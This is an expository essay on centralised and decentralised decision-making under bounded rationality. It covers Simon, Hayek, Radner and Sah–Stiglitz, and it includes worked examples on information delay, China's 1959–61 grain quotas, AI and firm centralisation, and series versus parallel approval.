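# Centralised and decentralised decision-making under bounded rationality

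## Bounded rationality and the two ways of placing a decision

Bounded rationality is Herbert Simon's term for choice limited by incomplete knowledge, limited foresight and limited capacity to compute. Simon, an American social scientist who won the 1978 Nobel prize in economics, introduced it in the 1950s to challenge economists' usual assumption that people know everything relevant and always find the best course. The idea bears on who should make a decision that affects many people or places. A decision is centralised when one person or body makes a single choice that binds all the parts, and decentralised when each part chooses for itself, whether or not the parts talk to each other.

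Economists debated the question most openly in the 1930s, when they disagreed about whether a socialist planner could use a country's resources as well as a market does. Mookherjee (2006), in *Decentralization, Hierarchies, and Incentives*, finds the same question in large firms, where head office may set prices and output or leave them to the divisions, and in utility regulation, where one federal authority may regulate alone or share the task with several state bodies. In all these cases, much depends on what the decision-makers are short of, whether facts, time or the ability to work things out.

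### Simon's case against the all-knowing chooser

Simon came to the problem in 1934–35 while studying public recreation in Milwaukee, which the school board and the city's public works department managed jointly. The heads of the two agencies seemed to agree on what the programme was for, yet they argued continually over how to split the money between physical maintenance and play supervision. According to economics textbooks, they should have shifted money from one use to the other until the last dollar did equal good in both. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) explained that they had no way to do this because nobody could measure what an extra dollar spent on either would achieve, and the managers' rough ideas about it clashed. One saw a playground as a green oasis in a crowded city, and the other saw it as a place for children to play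 together with adult help.

Simon argued that people in that position judge by a more immediate goal whose achievement they can observe, and that their knowledge, experience and workplace shape which goal they pick. He called this subgoal identification. He and a colleague, Dearborn, later found signs of it among businessmen who had read the same company case. Sales and accounting executives thought the company's main problem was sales, while manufacturing executives thought it was internal organisation. The data became available by chance rather than through a designed experiment, so they support the idea but don't show how common the habit is.

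Simon contrasted such cases with the classical theory, which requires a chooser to know every alternative, know or be able to compute the consequences of each, be certain how to value those consequences now and later, and be able to compare them all on one consistent scale. His lists of what limits real people vary. *Administrative Behavior* (1947), as quoted in *Herbert Simon's theories of organizations* (2019), names unconscious skills and habits, values and conceptions of purpose, and the extent of a person's knowledge. Looking back in 1978, he described the failures in that book as mostly not knowing the alternatives, not knowing what the outside world will do, and not being able to calculate consequences. The later list unfortunately omits habits and values, even though the Milwaukee quarrel was at least partly about what a playground is for. The term has since broadened further, and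 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* applies it to a wide range of theories that depart from perfect rationality, some describing how people choose and others advising them how to choose.

### Satisficing

Simon proposed replacing the search for the best option with satisficing, which means taking the first option that meets a set standard. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) shows how this simplifies a decision with the example of a house seller who receives offers day by day and must accept or refuse each before seeing the next. Simon proved that the best acceptance price for any day equals the price the seller can expect if he doesn't sell that day and sets all later acceptance prices optimally. The seller can calculate this price by working backwards from the last day.

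Suppose the seller receives one offer a day, equally likely to be $14,000, $16,000 or $18,000, and the house must be sold by day four. On day four the seller accepts any offer and can expect $16,000, so $16,000 is the right acceptance price on day three. A seller who reaches day three with that price can expect (16,000 + 16,000 + 18,000) / 3, or about $16,667, which becomes the acceptance price for day two. Repeating the calculation gives about $17,111 for day one. The arithmetic is easy, but the method needs the probability of every offer on every remaining day, which the seller does not know. Simon's seller starts with a high price, watches what offers come in, and adjusts the price until an offer meets it, without calculating any probabilities.

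In the general version, each action can lead to any of a set of outcomes. The chooser sorts these into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, rather than giving each a value and weighting it by its probability, then looks for an action whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory and stops on finding one. Such an action isn't guaranteed to exist. But the standard, which psychologists call the aspiration level, rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they aren't, so the chooser eventually finds an acceptable action. When several goals matter, each has its own minimum, and nobody has to decide how much of one is worth how much of another. Simon pointed out that the same method applies to a decision for a group, with one minimum for each member.

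Eight moves by each side from the middle of a chess game allow about 10²⁴ legal sequences. Simon looked only for a clearly winning line and, in two test positions, had to examine fewer than 100 sequences.

Economists raised two objections. George Stigler kept the assumption that people maximise but added the cost of search, so that a buyer looks at second-hand cars until the expected gain from one more look equals its cost. Simon answered that this makes the problem harder, because the buyer must now also estimate the costs and gains of searching. He conceded that a shifting aspiration level might lead to the same choices in the long run. Milton Friedman held that the gap between a satisfactory choice and the best one is too small to matter. Simon replied that the market data do not show this. For instance, Gary Becker, who was sympathetic to the classical theory, had shown in 1962 that demand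 curves slope downwards under many rules of choice besides maximising. The market data therefore do not favour either theory, and Simon's reply does not prove that people satisfice. The gap between a satisfactory choice and the best one matters more fundamentally, though, for the design of organisations.

### Organisations as a way past one mind

Simon observed in 1955 that under classical rationality the problems of a firm's internal structure "largely disappear", because whoever runs the firm can work out everything and tell everyone what to do. Structure becomes worth studying once the people in it have limited knowledge and ability. He later called organisations "machinery for coping with the limits" of human understanding and calculation. They cope by settling for good-enough choices, replacing remote goals with ones that people can see and measure, and dividing a decision among specialists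 connected by lines of communication and authority. Heukelom (2006), in *What Simon Says*, takes the central theme of Simon's research to be that people arrange themselves in structures of distributed decision-making to reach a degree of rationality that none could reach alone.

In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, Simon (1996) argues that organisations exist to get round human limits, and that an organisation which took all its important decisions at the centre would run into those same limits. He describes the top level of a large corporation as typically doing little more than allocating capital, choosing senior executives, and planning ahead for funds and new lines of business.

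Gottwald and Braun, in *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints*, tested whether limits on each member are enough to produce such a structure. Each unit in their model starts with a default way of acting, *q*, a probability for each possible action. On seeing the state of the world it may shift to a better-suited way of acting, *P*, but shifting takes information processing, which they measure by the Kullback–Leibler divergence *D*(*P*‖*q*), a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The unit maximises

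average utility − (1/β) × average *D*(*P*‖*q*)

where β stands for its capacity. At β = 0 it never leaves its default, and as β grows without limit it becomes the perfectly rational chooser. Gottwald and Braun then linked several such units and computed which arrangements did best. Over a wide range of tasks and capacities the winners generally had specialists at the bottom and coordinating units above them. A specialist meets fewer kinds of situation, so its default fits more often and it has less shifting to do, but something must then route each situation to the right specialist. This is good support for Simon's idea in principle. All the units serve one shared utility function, however, which is more harmony than Milwaukee's two agencies managed.

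### Sah's fallibility: time and attention

*Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* (Sah, 1991) starts from a plain description of how a person decides, because Raaj Sah thought that writers on bounded rationality had defined it too much by what it was not. People can extract only part of what matters from the data they have, since it takes time and effort to choose which of many possible explanations to check and then to examine the data. Taking longer may reduce some errors, but the matter to be decided and the circumstances around it may change in the meantime. People also have biases they do not notice. Sah gives the example of two eminent economists, Robert Solow and George Stigler, who might read the same data on a narrow question and come to markedly different opinions. Better incentives would not remove all these limits, because if they did, as Sah observed, the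 self-employed would never make mistakes.

Adding people does not fully solve this problem. Moore and Shannon proved that engineers can build a completely reliable system from enough unreliable components, but Sah objects that "enough" means infinitely many, at infinite cost. People also have to tell each other what they have found, and this communication is fallible. Messages change along the way, and group members shift their readings of the evidence towards one another's even when they gain nothing by conforming.

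Sah said that he did not stress raw computing power or data storage, and he expected both to matter less as information technology advanced. This difference from Simon affects where a decision should be made. If calculation is scarce, cheaper computing strengthens the case for one centre that works things out for everybody. But decisions will still be delayed at a centre with faster machines if the scarce resources are people's time, their judgement about what to look at and their ability to explain it to others. Sah probably drew the contrast too sharply. Simon also counted time and attention as scarce, and more computing power would not have helped the Milwaukee managers work out what a playground was for. But Simon's formal work concentrates on the burden of calculation, and that part of his argument has become dated faster.

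### Who knows, who works it out and who decides

Suppose ten farming districts need a seed each season. Either a ministry chooses one seed for all ten, or each district chooses its own. Soils differ between districts, and any choice can fail through bad weather or bad judgement. The districts share a mill, which works better when they grow similar crops. This case raises five separate questions: whether knowledge of the soils can reach the ministry before sowing, how many people should have to approve an untried seed, how likely all ten harvests are to fail together, whether trouble in one district spreads to the rest, and what ten separate choosers must do or give up to keep the mill running well.

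Discussions of centralisation often conflate who holds the information, who processes it, and who has the right to decide. In this case, the three can be separated.

| Arrangement | Holds the soil facts | Works out the likely yields | Chooses the seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry surveys and orders | Ministry | Ministry | Ministry |
| Field offices report, ministry orders | Districts | Field offices, each for its own district | Ministry |
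| Ministry laboratory advises | Districts, which send samples | Ministry | Each district |
| Districts on their own | Districts | Districts | Each district |

Whether the decision is centralised depends only on the last column. In the second row, the work is widely spread, but the ministry still makes one decision for everybody. Simon described organisations that work this way, in which people with the relevant skills establish each fact and send it to "collecting points", where someone puts the facts together and decides. Dispersing staff is a separate matter. IISE's *Z94.15*, a glossary of organisation terms, distinguishes physical decentralisation from decentralised authority and notes that management control over scattered sites can be centralised or decentralised.

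Even the right to decide can be divided. Production and marketing departments may each run their own affairs but have to use the same sales forecast, because, as Simon argued, it makes no sense for one to make goods based on one forecast while the other sells based on another. People can also transfer the right to decide without transferring what they know. In Simon's account of employment, a secretary lets the employer choose which letters she types because she has no strong preference among them and the employer cannot say in advance which ones will need typing. The economic model in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization* (2008) similarly holds information fixed. Knowledge of local conditions stays with the division managers, who have their own interests, and the firm's designer can move only the right to decide.

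Mookherjee explains that delegation can at best equal central control if communicating and processing information take no time or resources, the parts do not collude, and the centre can bind itself in advance to a rule for using their reports. Under these conditions the centre can reproduce the outcome of any delegated arrangement, a result economists call the Revelation Principle. In the farming case, the ministry would ask each district about its soil and order the seed that the district would have ended up with under delegation. It would issue ten different orders, so a centralised decision need not be uniform. Requiring a single seed for all districts is a further restriction.

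The result is one-sided as a guide to practice. Mookherjee himself says that most of this literature counts the drawbacks of delegating to people with their own interests but leaves out delegation's main advantages, which are that it saves communication and spreads the work of processing information. Once these are included, the ministry also has to allow for the time it takes to write, send, read and compare its ten reports before the sowing date.

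### Two words that mislead

"Hierarchy" has at least two meanings in this literature. In Simon's work on complex systems, it means parts nested within parts. He calls such a system nearly decomposable when interactions are strong within each part and weak between parts. Sah, drawing partly on joint work with Joseph Stiglitz, uses "hierarchy" for approval in sequence, where a project goes up to a second manager only if the first approves it, and the second must approve it too. He contrasts this with polyarchy, in which either manager can go ahead alone. "Series approval" and "parallel approval" are clearer names for these two arrangements. Whether approval is in series or in parallel is a separate question from whether the decision is centralised. For example, a minister who picks the seed alone has centralised the choice without any series of approvals. If ten districts may plant a new seed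 only when all ten consent, they have series approval but no centre.

Centralised government is also distinct from dictatorship. Sah calls a society more centralised when fewer people hold significant authority over it, so a dictatorship, with one such person, is the most centralised case. His example of a difference in degree is between two democracies, France and the more decentralised United States. The number of people who decide does not determine how they came to office or whether anyone can remove them. Sah's evidence makes this distinction easy to miss, because he links his prediction that centralised societies perform more erratically to the record of developing countries after the Second World War, where centralised authority mostly meant dictatorship.

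## Getting local knowledge to the person who decides

Before the ministry in the farming example can choose a seed, it has to learn what the districts know about their own land. Friedrich Hayek, an Austrian-born economist and critic of socialism, thought that central planning fails at this step. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) observed that the textbook problem of allocating resources assumes that someone already has all the facts. With those facts, the problem is a mathematical one that economists had already solved. In a real economy, the facts are scattered among many people, and no one has them all.

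Much of what Hayek had in mind is "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place" rather than scientific knowledge. Examples are which ship is about to sail half empty and which warehouse has spare stock when a supplier fails. These facts go out of date, and Hayek held that economic problems arise only because things change. They also become much less useful when summarised. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* points out that a central authority works from statistics, which lump together items that differ in place and quality. A ministry's table might list 40,000 hectares of loam without showing that half of it floods in April.

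Hayek concluded that the person on the spot should decide. But that person knows little about the rest of the economy, and Hayek's answer was the price system. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and people who use tin economise on it without having to know why it is scarce.

### Planning by trial and error

Hayek was joining what economists now call the socialist calculation debate. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, trace it to Ludwig von Mises, who claimed in 1920 that a planner could not allocate resources efficiently, because without private ownership of factories and machines there would be no market prices for them. Oskar Lange, a Polish socialist economist, replied in 1936 that a planning board could find the right prices by trial and error. The board would announce a price for each good, and the managers of state firms would treat it as given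 and choose their quantities by fixed rules. The board would then raise the prices of goods in shortage and lower the prices of those in surplus.

Lange's board sets prices centrally and leaves quantities to the managers, so it never needs to know the condition of anyone's soil. Lange thus already concedes a good deal to Hayek. Hayek answered this proposal in 1940, in a passage that Van Zandt and Radner quote at length in *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale* (1996). Lange's procedure assumes that conditions stay the same while the board searches for the right prices. In a changing world, Hayek wrote, the outcome "depends entirely on the speed with which the adjustments can be made".

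Suppose the right price climbs by $1 a week and each revision by a board closes half of the remaining gap. If the board revises weekly, its price will eventually be $1 too low just after each revision, compared with $10 if it revises every ten weeks. But traders also find prices by trial and error, so Hayek's objection holds only if they adjust faster than a board would. He had good reasons to expect this, though he didn't measure it.

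### How long it takes to combine reports

*The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing* (Radner, 1993) made it possible to calculate the delay between receiving information and acting on it. Roy Radner, an American economist, treated managers as information processors with limited capacity. He judged an organisation by this delay and by the number of managers it uses.

Schulte and Grüner (2003), in *Speed and Quality of Collective Decision Making, I*, set out his fastest arrangement step by step. Suppose *N* reports arrive at once and *P* managers share them equally. Each manager reads one report per unit of time and combines it with what he has so far, for instance by adding it to a total or by keeping the better of two options. After *N*/*P* units, each manager holds a single result. Half of them then pass their results to the other half, who need one more unit to read and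 combine them. The managers who are still working repeat this until one person holds the answer. Every round halves the number of managers, so there are log₂*P* rounds, and the total delay is

*N*/*P* + log₂*P*

when *P* is a power of two that divides *N*. For 64 reports this gives:

| Managers | Reading the reports | Combining the results | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 0 | 64 |
| 8 | 8 | 3 | 11 |
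| 16 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 32 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 64 | 1 | 6 | 7 |

The first few managers save a great deal of time and the last 32 save none, because doubling the staff halves the reading but adds a round of combining. A cleverer arrangement wouldn't remove the delay, because a manager can merge only two items at a time. Each round can at best halve the number of separate items, so going from 64 items to one takes at least six rounds. Van Zandt (1994), in *Hierarchical computation of the resource allocation problem*, gives this minimum as log₂*N*, rounded up, for managers who can all see each other's results instantly. Radner's managers take longer because they also have to read each other's messages.

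The time needed also depends on the shape of the organisation. With one boss and eight field officers who all report directly to him, 64 reports take 16 units of time, because each officer reads eight reports and the boss then reads the eight results one after another. With 32 field officers they take 34, because the boss has 32 results to read. Schulte and Grüner also let managers sometimes discard the better of two options by mistake. Radner's tree still picked the best option more often than the two more regular hierarchies they compared it with, so its speed did not make it less accurate.

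Nicholas Kaldor argued in 1934 that a firm can't expand its coordinating ability simply by hiring, because each decision depends on all the others and "must therefore pass through a single brain". In Radner's model, the last manager has to wait for everyone else but isn't overloaded. The wait grows slowly, from six rounds for 64 reports to 20 for a million, so how much it matters depends on whether a round takes a minute or a month. The model covers only information that managers can combine in any order, such as sums and rankings. Knowledge like that of Hayek's half-empty ship can't be combined this way, so Radner's model probably underestimates the delay in passing it on.

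### What delay costs

How much a delay matters depends on how fast conditions change. Suppose the level of a crop pest in each district equals 0.9 times last period's level plus a random shock, with levels measured from their average. The best estimate of the current level from a reading *d* periods old is 0.9^*d* times that reading, and it explains 0.9^(2*d*) of the variance in the current level. A reading one period old explains 81%. At seven periods, the shortest possible delay for 64 reports in Radner's model, a reading explains 23%. At eleven periods, the delay with eight managers, it explains about 10%. A single official who reads all 64 reports learns practically nothing about the present level.

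Gathering more data can therefore make a decision worse. Meagher, Orbay and Van Zandt (2001), in *Hierarchy Size and Environmental Uncertainty*, studied a firm that tracks one changing quantity through imperfect readings. If it takes *n* fresh readings every period and needs *d* periods to combine them, its average squared error is

(variance of one reading's error)/*n* + *d* × (variance of one period's change)

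More readings shrink the first term but raise *d*. Suppose the reading error has variance 16, each period's change has variance 1, and combining *n* readings takes log₂*n* periods. The error is 16 with one reading, 6 with four, 5 with eight or sixteen, and 5.5 with 32. If the variance of each change rises to 4, the best number of readings falls to between two and four. Meagher and colleagues found that if managers cost nothing, the best staff size keeps growing as the environment becomes calmer. If managers are paid, the best staff size is largest at a moderate rate of change, because a few people can keep up with an environment that hardly changes.

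Van Zandt and Radner's 1996 paper describes a case where a single manager should make each forecast, even though extra managers cost nothing. They write that when things change fast enough, a manager may prefer today's newspaper to a subordinate's summary of the last five days.

A firm can avoid part of the delay by letting its divisions make some decisions. In Van Zandt's example, a central office allocates a resource among 64 shops. Without divisions, the central office uses information that is 10 periods old. With eight divisions that each allocate their share among eight shops, the division offices use information that is 7 periods old. However, the central office's information is then 14 periods old, and the total number of calculations rises from 193 to 225.

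### When a wider view is worth the wait

Delay is a reason not to pool information, but Van Zandt and Radner (1999), in a revised version of their paper, weigh it against two advantages of size. In their model, a firm sets output each period to meet the total demand of its sales offices. They ask whether one large firm can forecast that demand at a lower cost per office than several small ones.

The first advantage is diversification. If demand at each office varies independently, the ups and downs partly cancel out, so total demand is steadier relative to its size. The second is shared information, which they call the Arrow effect after the economist Kenneth Arrow. News from one office may help predict demand at the others, so a large firm can use the same processing work for several offices. The drawback is aggregation delay, the time spent collecting and combining information before a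 central decision can use it. Using recent news from one office leaves less room for recent news from another.

Which effect is larger depends on how the offices are related. If they all follow one common trend with some noise, the large firm always does better, because it can copy a small firm's forecasting procedure and apply the result everywhere. If the offices are unrelated, there is nothing to share. A large firm with unlimited processing ability would then do as well as many small ones by copying each of them, but a firm with real managers would need time to add up the separate forecasts, which would be old by the time they finished. Its costs per office would eventually rise as it grew. In mixed cases there may be a best size.

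Moeller and Krishnamachari (2026), in *A Theory of Information Architecture for Networked Decisions*, calculate how old a complete view can be before a fresh local one is more informative. In their simplest example, two sensors track unrelated quantities whose current average must be estimated. A fresh reading from one sensor explains half of the variance. With persistence of 0.9 per period, readings from both explain 53% when they are three periods old and 43% when they are four, so the single fresh reading is more informative from the fourth period on. Fresh local knowledge is a poor guide to a decision that depends equally on many sources. With 64 sensors, one fresh reading would explain under 2% of the variance in the average, while the ministry's seven-period-old view would explain 23%.

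Most decisions depend partly on one's own conditions and partly on other people's. Moeller and Krishnamachari model this with a shared resource. Suppose ten districts with unrelated conditions each decide how much to plant, and all of them use one mill that becomes congested. Let *q* measure how fast a district's own costs rise as it plants more, and γ how fast the mill's costs rise with the total. The share of the avoidable loss that remains when each district knows only its own current conditions is

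η = 9γ² / [(*q* + γ)(*q* + 9γ)]

and fresh local knowledge wins once the complete view is older than ½ ln[1/(1 − η)] coherence times. A coherence time measures how long conditions persist, and it is about 9.5 periods when persistence is 0.9.

| Congestion relative to own costs (γ/*q*) | Loss remaining with local knowledge only (η) | Age at which the complete view stops being better |
|---|---|---|
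| 0.1 | 4% | 0.2 periods |
| 1 | 45% | 2.8 periods |
| 10 | 90% | 10.9 periods |

Combining ten reports takes at least four rounds. If a round lasts one period, the districts should decide for themselves in the first two cases and the ministry should decide in the third. The comparison leaves out a compromise in which each district uses its own fresh reading together with an old report on the others. This is never worse than using local knowledge alone, because each district is free to ignore the old report.

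The districts might also do without a ministry and pass on what they know to their neighbours. Carpentiero, Scala and colleagues (2026), in *A Fundamental Limit in Decentralized Decision-Making*, prove that this leaves a higher chance of error than an ideal centre would have, however many observations are made. Their agents make repeated observations to work out which of several hypotheses is true, and information travels one link of the network at a time. The ideal centre receives every observation instantly. Every agent's chance of error falls at the same exponential rate as the centre's but stays larger by some factor, which can reach orders of magnitude in some networks. Even the best possible method of sharing can't close this gap, because the latest observations from distant agents haven't arrived yet. Radner's managers can't receive every observation instantly either, so the proof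 doesn't show that a real ministry would do better than the districts.

### Grain procurement in China, 1959–61

Between 16.5 and 45 million people died in China's Great Famine, most of them in the rural areas that grew the food. In *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, Meng, Qian and Yared (2015) attribute a large part of the deaths to a central plan based on old information.

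The 1959 harvest was poor and the government took more grain than usual, yet the countryside in the 19 provinces studied kept about 2,329 calories per person per day. That was more than the estimated 804 needed to prevent deaths and the 1,871 needed for heavy labour and healthy children. Since there was enough food on average, some places must have had far less than others.

The famine was worse in places that grew more grain for their population. Meng and colleagues compared provinces from 1953 to 1982, relating deaths in each year to the previous harvest and allowing for total population, urban population and nationwide changes. In ordinary years, harvests and deaths were unrelated, but in the famine years a province with 1% more grain for its population had about 0.14% more deaths. Because officials had exaggerated harvests, the researchers estimated output from weather, land, soil suitability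 and rural population, using the relationship that held outside the exaggerated years. They also used the number of survivors from each birth year in the 1990 census to compare 511 counties, and again found that the famine had hit hardest where conditions for growing grain were good.

Meng and colleagues explain this by how the government set quotas. A committee of about seven people made almost all procurement decisions. Verifying a harvest often took over a year, so officials based each quota on harvests from two or more years earlier, and they could not easily change it once the new crop was in. Officials aimed to take everything above what a region needed for food and seed, so productive regions gave up a larger share. The researchers illustrate the result with two farming regions and a city that each need 100 tons of food. In a normal year, region A grows 250 tons and region B grows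 170. One year in five, both harvests fall by a fifth. The government fixes its quotas in advance so that everyone can expect an equal amount of food.

| Tons of grain | Region A | Region B | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 240 | 163 | 0 |
| Fixed quota | gives 106 | gives 29 | receives 134 |
| Harvest in a bad year | 200 | 136 | 0 |
| Food left in a bad year | 94 | 107 | 134 |

Region A starves even though it grew the most food. The country has 336 tons and needs 300, so a government that could see the harvest and revise its quotas could give each region 112 tons.

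To measure how much this mattered, the researchers reconstructed each province's expected harvest for 1954–64 from output two years earlier and past growth, and compared it with the actual harvest. Death rates were normal where the harvest met expectations and rose as it fell further short. Their estimates imply about 10.3 deaths per thousand people a year with no shortfalls, close to the 10.7 recorded just before the famine. They estimate that the rigid quotas explain 43% of the famine deaths. The figure is 32% after allowing for political zeal, and 43% again after also allowing for nationwide changes from year to year.

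The main rival explanation is that more people died in some provinces because their leaders were more zealous in carrying out the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign to industrialise and collectivise rapidly. Meng and colleagues tested this with measures of zeal from earlier research, including participation in communal dining halls, the size of political purges and the diversion of land from grain. The more productive provinces were, if anything, less zealous. A typical difference in productivity was associated with a 0.50 standard deviation difference in famine deaths, compared with 0.02 for a typical difference in zeal. Another explanation is that the government favoured the cities. The estimates suggest this but are too imprecise to confirm it. An earlier study by Kung and Chen attributed about 16% of the deaths to political radicalism, which is compatible with the quotas also having an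 effect.

The study gives strong evidence that rigid quotas killed people, but weaker evidence that slow information made the quotas rigid. Some warnings arrived in time. The defence minister, Peng Dehuai, warned of famine in July 1959, before that year's procurement, but other leaders refused to believe him. The government also had a reason to ignore local reports, since local officials often misstated their harvests. The data can't separate the harm done by taking too much grain from the harm done by sending relief too late. After the famine, the government kept much the same system but reduced procurement from almost 30% of output in 1960 to about 10% by 1965, and no comparable famine followed. A centre with old information can apparently avoid disaster if it leaves a large enough margin for its own mistakes.

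### Whether AI removes Hayek's problem

China's planners in 1959 had poor roads, few telephones and too few statisticians. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI weakens Hayek's case for decentralisation by turning knowledge that people could not write down into data, and by letting one decision-maker process far more of it.

In their model, headquarters and several local managers put effort into a joint business, and whoever owns an asset controls its use. A manager who owns her café has more reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes, because she keeps something of value if she falls out with headquarters. Central ownership allows the company to run the cafés together, which multiplies the value of each manager's effort by λ. If only the manager can hold her local knowledge, she should own the café, however large λ is. Once headquarters can acquire that knowledge, the answer depends on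 how many of the *N* cafés it can keep track of. Call this number *K*, and let α be the share of a manager's contribution that she could make without headquarters. For otherwise similar cafés, central ownership is certain to be better if

λ > (*N*/*K*) × [1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)]

With ten cafés and α = 0.2, coordination has to multiply the value of effort more than sixfold if headquarters can follow only two of them. If it can follow all ten, a gain of about 25% is enough.

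Brynjolfsson and Hitzig draw their evidence mostly from American retailing. In the 1980s the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used an expert system to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to head office by satellite from 1987 and chose their stock centrally. Single-shop businesses' share of retail sales and employment fell from about half in 1977 to a third in 2007. This evidence fits their argument, but it predates modern AI, and chains may have grown for other reasons, such as buying power. Brynjolfsson's earlier research with co-authors pointed the other way. It linked information technology to smaller firms and to more decentralised decisions within firms, as Van Zandt and Radner noted in 1999.

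Van Zandt and Radner suggested that better technology speeds up a firm's competitors as well as its managers. In a later theoretical paper, *Structure and Returns to Scale of Realtime Hierarchical Resource Allocation*, faster processing makes the best hierarchy larger and less decentralised internally, while faster change makes it smaller and more decentralised. In the pest example, processing reports ten times as fast would cut the ministry's delay from 7 periods to 0.7 and raise what it can explain from 23% to 86%. If conditions also changed ten times as fast, the figure would return to 23%. Prices and competitors' plans may well start to change faster, but soils will not, so AI should favour the centre more in decisions that depend on soils than in those that depend on prices or competitors' plans.

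In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb replies to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig that headquarters has unwritten knowledge too. In a franchise, the manual already spells out much of what the local manager does, while head office holds the hard-to-copy skills in marketing and supply. If AI makes those skills available to anyone, a restaurant owner can forecast demand without belonging to a chain. Goldfarb also doubts that a model of who owns a café can support conclusions about socialism. Both objections seem right to me about the model, since it has no prices or competing firms, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge could flow outwards from headquarters. They still expect centralisation where the parts depend heavily on one another.

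The dispute depends a good deal on the kind of local knowledge involved. Hayek's examples, the half-empty ship and the spare stock, are facts that someone can write down, and firms now record many such facts automatically. Computing has made these facts much easier to send to a centre, though people may still distort what they report.

Skill that people can't put into words is harder to pass on. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point out that AI can learn some of it from recordings of experts at work. This works best for common situations, which provide many examples. In 2025 they still saw a human advantage in rare cases and in reading people face to face, but they expected it to shrink. Even a perfect copy of such skill doesn't remove the delay in sending information to a distant decision-maker. A radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to travel from Earth to Mars, so a rover there has to make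 some decisions itself.

Other local knowledge doesn't exist until someone makes the effort to find it out. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model people who learn about their own circumstances and, in doing so, add a little to what everyone knows. AI that gives good advice for each person's situation makes this effort less worthwhile. According to the Stone Center's research summary, *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), the shared stock of useful knowledge could in the extreme case gradually disappear. This is a theoretical possibility that nobody has yet measured. If the effect is real, managers may stop learning anything new when headquarters takes over their decisions because it has learned what they know.

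## One approval or several: how screening produces different errors

A decision-maker with all the relevant facts can still misjudge them. A ministry that tests an untried seed may reject a good one (an omission error) or approve a bad one (a commission error). *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, by Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz (1984; final version 1986), examines how these errors depend on who has to approve. It compares series approval, in which two screeners must both consent, with parallel approval, in which either one's consent is enough.

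Suppose each of two screeners accepts a project with probability *p*, and their errors are independent. Series approval requires both to accept, so a project passes with probability *p*². Parallel approval rejects a project only if both screeners do, so it passes with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)². Compared with a single screener, series approval accepts fewer projects, both good and bad, and parallel approval accepts more of both. Series approval therefore produces more omission errors (rejected good projects), and parallel approval produces more commission errors (accepted bad projects). If screeners never made mistakes, both arrangements would accept the same projects.

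### Why the better arrangement depends on the proposals

Suppose each screener accepts 80% of good seeds and 30% of bad ones, and that accepting a good seed gains 1 while accepting a bad one loses 1. Under series approval, where two independent screeners must both accept a seed, 64% of good seeds and 9% of bad ones pass. If half the seeds are good, the average value per seed screened is 0.5 × 0.64 − 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.275.

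| Arrangement | Good seeds accepted | Bad seeds accepted | Value if 50% are good | Value if 80% are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One screener | 80% | 30% | 0.250 | 0.580 |
| Series approval | 64% | 9% | 0.275 | 0.494 |
| Parallel approval | 96% | 51% | 0.225 | 0.666 |

Series approval is better when half the seeds are good, and parallel approval is better when 80% are. Sah and Stiglitz explain in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* that the two arrangements give different results only when the screeners disagree. Series approval then rejects the seed and parallel approval accepts it, so the choice depends on whether seeds with split verdicts are worth having.

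These screeners disagree about 32% of good seeds (2 × 0.8 × 0.2) and 42% of bad ones (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). If half of all seeds are good, only 43% of those with split verdicts are good, and accepting them, as parallel approval does, loses 0.05 per proposal. If 80% of all seeds are good, 75% of those with split verdicts are good, and accepting them gains 0.172 per proposal. Parallel approval is better than requiring both approvals when more than 57% of all seeds are good.

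The better arrangement also depends on which error screeners are more likely to make. When accepting every project would just break even, parallel approval is better if a screener is more likely to reject a good project than to accept a bad one. The screeners above have the opposite tendency. With stricter screeners, who accept 70% of good seeds and 20% of bad ones, the two arrangements' values for an even mix swap.

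Long chains of approval can make organisations miss many good opportunities. New product proposals at Procter & Gamble often went through more than 40 reviews before they reached the chief executive. If each reviewer independently passed 95% of good proposals, only 13% would survive 40 reviews. Sah gives photocopying as an example where parallel approval helped. Almost all the major office equipment companies saw no attractive market for it, but Xerox did, and it didn't need the others' consent.

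### Committees

Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extended the analysis to a committee of *n* members that accepts a project if at least *k* of them vote for it. The probability of acceptance is

Σ C(*n*, *j*) *p*^*j* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *j*), summed from *j* = *k* to *n*

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* members out of *n*. Requiring all *n* votes gives the same result as series approval, and requiring one vote gives the same result as parallel approval.

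Sah explains that the best *k* is the smallest number of votes for which a project receiving exactly that many is worth accepting on average. With the original screeners, each vote in favour multiplies the odds that a seed is good by 0.8/0.3, or 2.67, and each vote against multiplies them by 0.2/0.7, or 0.29. Suppose five members judge seeds of which half are good. If two vote in favour and three against, the odds that the seed is good are 0.17 to 1. A third vote in favour, leaving two against, raises them to 1.55 to 1. Since the stakes are equal, the committee should accept a seed when the odds are better than even, so it should require three votes.

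| Votes required out of five | Good seeds accepted | Bad seeds accepted | Value if 50% are good | Value if 20% are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 83% | 0.08 | −0.47 |
| 2 | 99% | 47% | 0.26 | −0.18 |
| 3 | 94% | 16% | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 74% | 3% | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 33% | 0.2% | 0.16 | 0.06 |

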